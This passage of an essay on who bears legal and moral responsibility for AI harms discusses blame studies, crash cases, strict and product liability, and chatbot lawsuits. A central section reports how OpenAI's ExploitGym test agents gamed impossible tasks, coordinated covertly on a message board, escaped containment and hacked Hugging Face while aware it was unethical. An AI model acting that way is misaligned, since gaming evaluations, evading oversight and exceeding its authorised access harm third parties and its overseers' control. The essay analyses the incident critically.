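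Only the researchers lost money from the lies, and they lost little, so these studies can't show that people would be as relaxed about a decision that might kill someone. The language models dated from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may refuse more often. The studies also measured how people behave, not whom others blame afterwards.

### Dividing the blame

Edmond Awad and colleagues (2020) asked people to assign blame for hypothetical crashes in which a car with both a human and an automated driver killed a pedestrian. When only one driver had made a mistake, people blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. When both had made mistakes, people blamed the machine less than the human. Awad and colleagues feared that juries would therefore be too lenient with the makers of automated cars.

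Yochanan Bigman and colleagues (2023) found a similar leniency in eight studies of sex discrimination in hiring. People were less outraged when an algorithm had turned women down than when a human recruiter had, and less willing to hold the company responsible. This was mainly because they didn't think of an algorithm as prejudiced. This is the best experimental support for Dupuy, because the women lost the same jobs either way, but people minded less when they saw no wicked motive.

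Some people blame the machine itself. In three studies, Minjoo Joo (2024) found that people blame an AI system more if they think it has a humanlike mind, and warned that companies could use their systems as scapegoats. Gabriel Lima and colleagues (2021) surveyed 3,559 people and found that many wanted to punish automated agents, even though they did not think the agents had mental states. Nor did they expect the punishment to deter anyone or achieve retribution.

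The participants in these studies judged short invented stories, and the researchers had already listed who could be blamed. A jury hears weeks of evidence, including evidence about what a company knew, and may judge differently. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami decided a case about a 2019 crash in which a Tesla ran through a junction with its driver-assistance system on while the driver was looking for his phone. The car hit a young couple who had stopped beside the road, killing the woman and badly injuring her boyfriend. The jurors were not asked to assign any responsibility to the software. They assigned 67 percent to the driver and 33 percent to Tesla, and ordered the company to pay about 243 million dollars.

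Criminal courts may blame the person nearest to the machine. After the Uber crash in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors did not charge the company, whose engineers had switched off the emergency braking. They charged Rafaela Vasquez, the employee in the driver's seat, who had been streaming a television show. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a *moral crumple zone*, because that person absorbs the blame as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. Vasquez was negligent, but the people who had decided to rely on her attention alone faced no criminal charge.

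### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, sent two staff members to investigate with a researcher from Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the best account of the agents' behaviour.

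OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well agents can attack software. It launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible, and agents given those tasks began looking for ways to cheat. Some noticed signs of other agents, and on the evening of 8 July one of them started a shared message board. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files there. They assigned one another work, and some persuaded others to spoil their own chances for the benefit of the group. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which began on 11 July and had largely died down a day later.

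According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, OpenAI first reported that the agents were trying to steal the test solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Within hours of finding one another, the agents had found a way to produce the right answers. But they predicted that the scorer would check the record of their work and reject any answer obtained by cheating. OpenAI had never included that check, so the agents could have passed with the answers they already had, without the break-in.

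Claims about what the agents "wanted" and "expected" are inferred from the reasoning they wrote as they worked, which may be misleading. In that reasoning, the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but joined because it might help the group. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack started, more than 90 percent quickly took part. At least one refused, and a reader in the online discussion *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning* wanted to know its name so that people could honour it.

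The investigators spent six days at OpenAI. The company chose the period they could examine and could remove unpublished information, though the investigators say they noted any omission important to their conclusions. They could not question the main model involved, and they relied on other AI agents to read most of the material because there was so much of it. They had also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards. Their report is therefore good evidence of what the agents did, but it can't settle whether OpenAI was careless.

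California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and deliberately tested them without the protections it builds into its public products. It also alleges that, in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped, and that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. According to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

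The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that an OpenAI spokesman replied that the suit singles the company out for a problem "that's been identified by every major AI lab". The reply may show that California is being selective, but it doesn't help OpenAI argue that the harm was unforeseeable. If every major lab had noticed that agents escape, OpenAI will find it harder to claim that nobody could have expected these agents to escape.

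### Who intended, foresaw or neglected what

People who did what the agents did would have intended the break-in as a means of finding out about the scorer, but they would not have intended any damage to Hugging Face for its own sake. Whether an agent can be guilty of anything is a separate question. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, said, "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines" (Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*).

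Bonta's lawyers complain in the suit that talk of "rogue" AI has distracted people from what OpenAI did. They have a point, because "rogue" suggests that the agents escaped on their own and leaves out who built the system meant to contain them. But the lawyers go too far when they write of "OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face", because nobody at OpenAI appears to have wanted the attack, and testing software badly is not the same as attacking someone.

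That leaves foresight and negligence. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, by one of the investigators, describes how unexpected the scale of the cooperation was. The investigator had supposed that the attack came from one original agent or that OpenAI had set up the agents as a group, but instead found hundreds that OpenAI had meant to keep apart. This makes "entirely foreseeable" look exaggerated, but people can be negligent without foreseeing the details of the harm. A woman who lights a bonfire in a high wind need not know which shed will burn, or that the neighbour keeps petrol in it. OpenAI was testing how well agents could break into computers, so it had reason to worry that some would break into the wrong ones, even if nobody imagined 700 of them doing it together.

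How much blame OpenAI deserves depends largely on what its staff noticed beforehand. The company told the investigators that a model had first gained administrator access to one of its internal systems on 26 June, almost two weeks before the message board appeared. It has also said publicly that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May. If staff knew this at the time and carried on, they foresaw a risk of this kind and accepted it. If they found out only afterwards, nobody had been watching closely enough, which would be negligence unless the signs were very hard to see. An escape that has already happened is a much firmer warning than the one the managers at Fukushima had, which was a calculation about a wave of a kind nobody had recorded there.

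Blaming particular employees is harder. The company may have divided the work between people who removed the safeguards, built the test environment and watched the agents, and the published accounts don't show who knew what. The designers of ExploitGym have a better excuse, because it can be hard to tell whether a flaw in a program can be exploited. One reader in the online discussion quotes an estimate from the investigators' report that 30 to 40 percent of the target programs were impossible to exploit, and wants researchers to stop using the test. Anyone who keeps setting such tasks without better containment after July 2026 knows what they can lead to.

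California also mentions attacks on foreign government databases of health information. According to the California Attorney General, OpenAI has refused to give details of all the incidents it knows about, and has answered subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. If that is true, the question of blame is simpler here, because people at OpenAI, rather than the agents, decided how much to tell the state's investigators. The agents' unpredictability would not excuse those people for withholding what they knew.

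### Paying without being at fault

Under *strict liability*, a person must pay for a harm even if he took every reasonable care, so the victim doesn't have to prove negligence. The classic English case is *Rylands v Fletcher*, which the House of Lords decided in 1868. John Rylands had hired competent contractors to build a reservoir. Water burst through old mine shafts beneath it and flooded Thomas Fletcher's mine. Rylands had not been careless himself, but he had to pay because he had brought onto his land something "likely to do mischief if it escapes". American courts apply similar rules to blasting and to keeping wild animals. Courts could perhaps extend these rules to testing AI agents that can attack computers, but no court is known to have done so.

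Strict liability can prevent harm as well as pay for it. Suppose that a test is worth 15,000 dollars to a laboratory but, even with every reasonable precaution, has a one in a thousand chance of letting agents escape and do 20 million dollars' worth of damage to other people. The expected damage is 20,000 dollars. Courts in negligence cases usually ask how carefully people did something and seldom whether it was worth doing, so a careful laboratory would expect to pay nothing and would run the test. If it had to pay regardless of fault, it would expect to lose 5,000 dollars and would not run the test.

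*Product liability* applies a similar idea to manufacturers. The injured person has to show that a product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but not that the maker was careless. The European Union's Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product. Courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning, and a manufacturer remains liable for a product designed so that it can develop unexpected behaviour. The parents in Matthias's story could therefore sue the maker of the robot dog even if nobody could have predicted that it would gallop. If a case is so technical that proof is excessively difficult, a court can presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the injury, as long as this is likely.

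Under the directive, a manufacturer can generally escape liability by proving that scientific knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, although member states may remove this defence. Only individuals can claim compensation, and only for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm and certain losses of property and data. Hugging Face could not have claimed under the directive, because it is a company and because the agents that attacked it were experimental models that OpenAI had not put on the market.

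The AI Liability Directive, a second European proposal, would have helped people who had to prove fault. Proposed by the European Commission in 2022, it would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and presume, in some cases, that a company's fault caused what its system did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. If an algorithm unfairly rejects a job applicant, the applicant has no injury or damaged property to claim for under the product rules and must still rely on national law and on laws against discrimination.

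American plaintiffs are trying several legal routes. In September 2026, for example, a nonprofit called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack under California's law against computer crime. LASST wants the court to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). It argues that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). This argument resembles the rule that an employer must pay for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

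LASST also relies on a California law that took effect in January 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes its main provision, which bars a company that developed or used an AI system from arguing in its defense that the system "autonomously caused the harm". This removes the excuse that Matthias thought makers would have, but it does not make them strictly liable, because defendants can still dispute whether they caused the harm or could have foreseen it. Another difficulty for LASST is that the computer crime law applies to someone who "knowingly" gains access without permission, and OpenAI says it learned of the attack from the victim. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports LASST's accusation that the company knew its agents were out of control. If LASST proves this, it will still have to persuade a court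 that knowing the agents were out of control amounts to knowing about the break-in.

Families have also sued the makers of chatbots. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother whose teenage son had died by suicide to bring product liability claims against Character.AI over the design of its app. The case ended in a settlement, so no jury decided whether the app was defective. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, who also died by suicide, sued OpenAI in California. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said that perfection was "impossible" but that the death was "avoidable", according to Insurance Journal's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI's Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025). Both may be true, since a company can't prevent every death among hundreds of millions of users but may still have been able to prevent this one.

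The Canadian province of British Columbia has sued OpenAI over a mass school shooting, alleging that the company failed to report the shooter's violent activity on ChatGPT. Although the shooter was clearly to blame, the province also looked for others who might have stopped the shooting, instead of treating the deaths as fate.

### Costs and guilt

Those who think liability closes the responsibility gap can point out that it compensates victims and gives companies a reason to be careful, whether or not anyone is guilty. Legislatures can also decide in advance who pays, so courts don't have to work out what happened inside a neural network.

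The usual objection to strict liability is that it distributes costs without settling who is guilty. Rylands paid for the flood, though he had done nothing to be ashamed of. Japanese law made TEPCO compensate the evacuees from Fukushima without proof of fault, but many of them still wanted a court to find somebody guilty. A rich company may even treat compensation as the price of doing something dangerous. If it settles early, the public may never learn what its managers knew.

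The objection holds for purely strict liability, but civil courts can also punish and demand explanations. The Miami jury awarded 243 million dollars against Tesla, of which 200 million were *punitive damages*, meant to punish especially bad conduct rather than repair a loss. A civil trial can also reveal internal messages and make managers explain themselves under oath, which is much of what Kiener means by answering for a harm. Where nobody was at fault, a court has no guilt to find, and paying the victims promptly may be the best anyone can do.

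A more serious difficulty is that courts sometimes can't tell which people a machine harmed. Suppose again that a new version of a chatbot adds 10,000 cases of serious self-harm to the million that would have occurred among its users anyway. American civil courts normally require a plaintiff to show that the defendant more likely than not caused her injury. For each of the 1,010,000 people, the chance that the new version caused the injury is about 1 percent. If they all sued with no other evidence, they would all lose, and the company would pay nothing for the 10,000 additional injuries. Removing the need to prove fault wouldn't help them, because they would still have to prove causation.

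One partial remedy is a British compensation scheme for nuclear workers with cancer, which makes reduced payments when there is at least a 20 percent chance that radiation caused the disease and full payments from 50 percent. A worker with a 1 percent chance would still get nothing. Another is for a state to sue on behalf of the public. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports one such suit. In law, a public nuisance is something that interferes with the rights of a whole community, such as a factory that fouls a town's air. The state doesn't have to match each injury to a cause, and it can ask a court to order the defendant to remove the danger.

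There is a precedent in California, where ten cities and counties sued paint companies because lead paint in old houses can damage children's brains. They did not have to prove whose paint was on which wall or which children it had harmed. The courts held three companies liable because they had promoted the paint for indoor use while knowing that it was dangerous. In 2019 the three companies agreed to pay 305 million dollars, mostly to make houses safe.

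Even a public nuisance suit needs a defendant who has created a danger. In the example of the hundred firms that replace their workers with AI, no manager sells a defective product or breaks into anyone's computer, and each decision is lawful. No court could order the firms to pay for the slump under any of these rules. A legislature could, without accusing anyone, tax automation and give the money to people who had lost their jobs.
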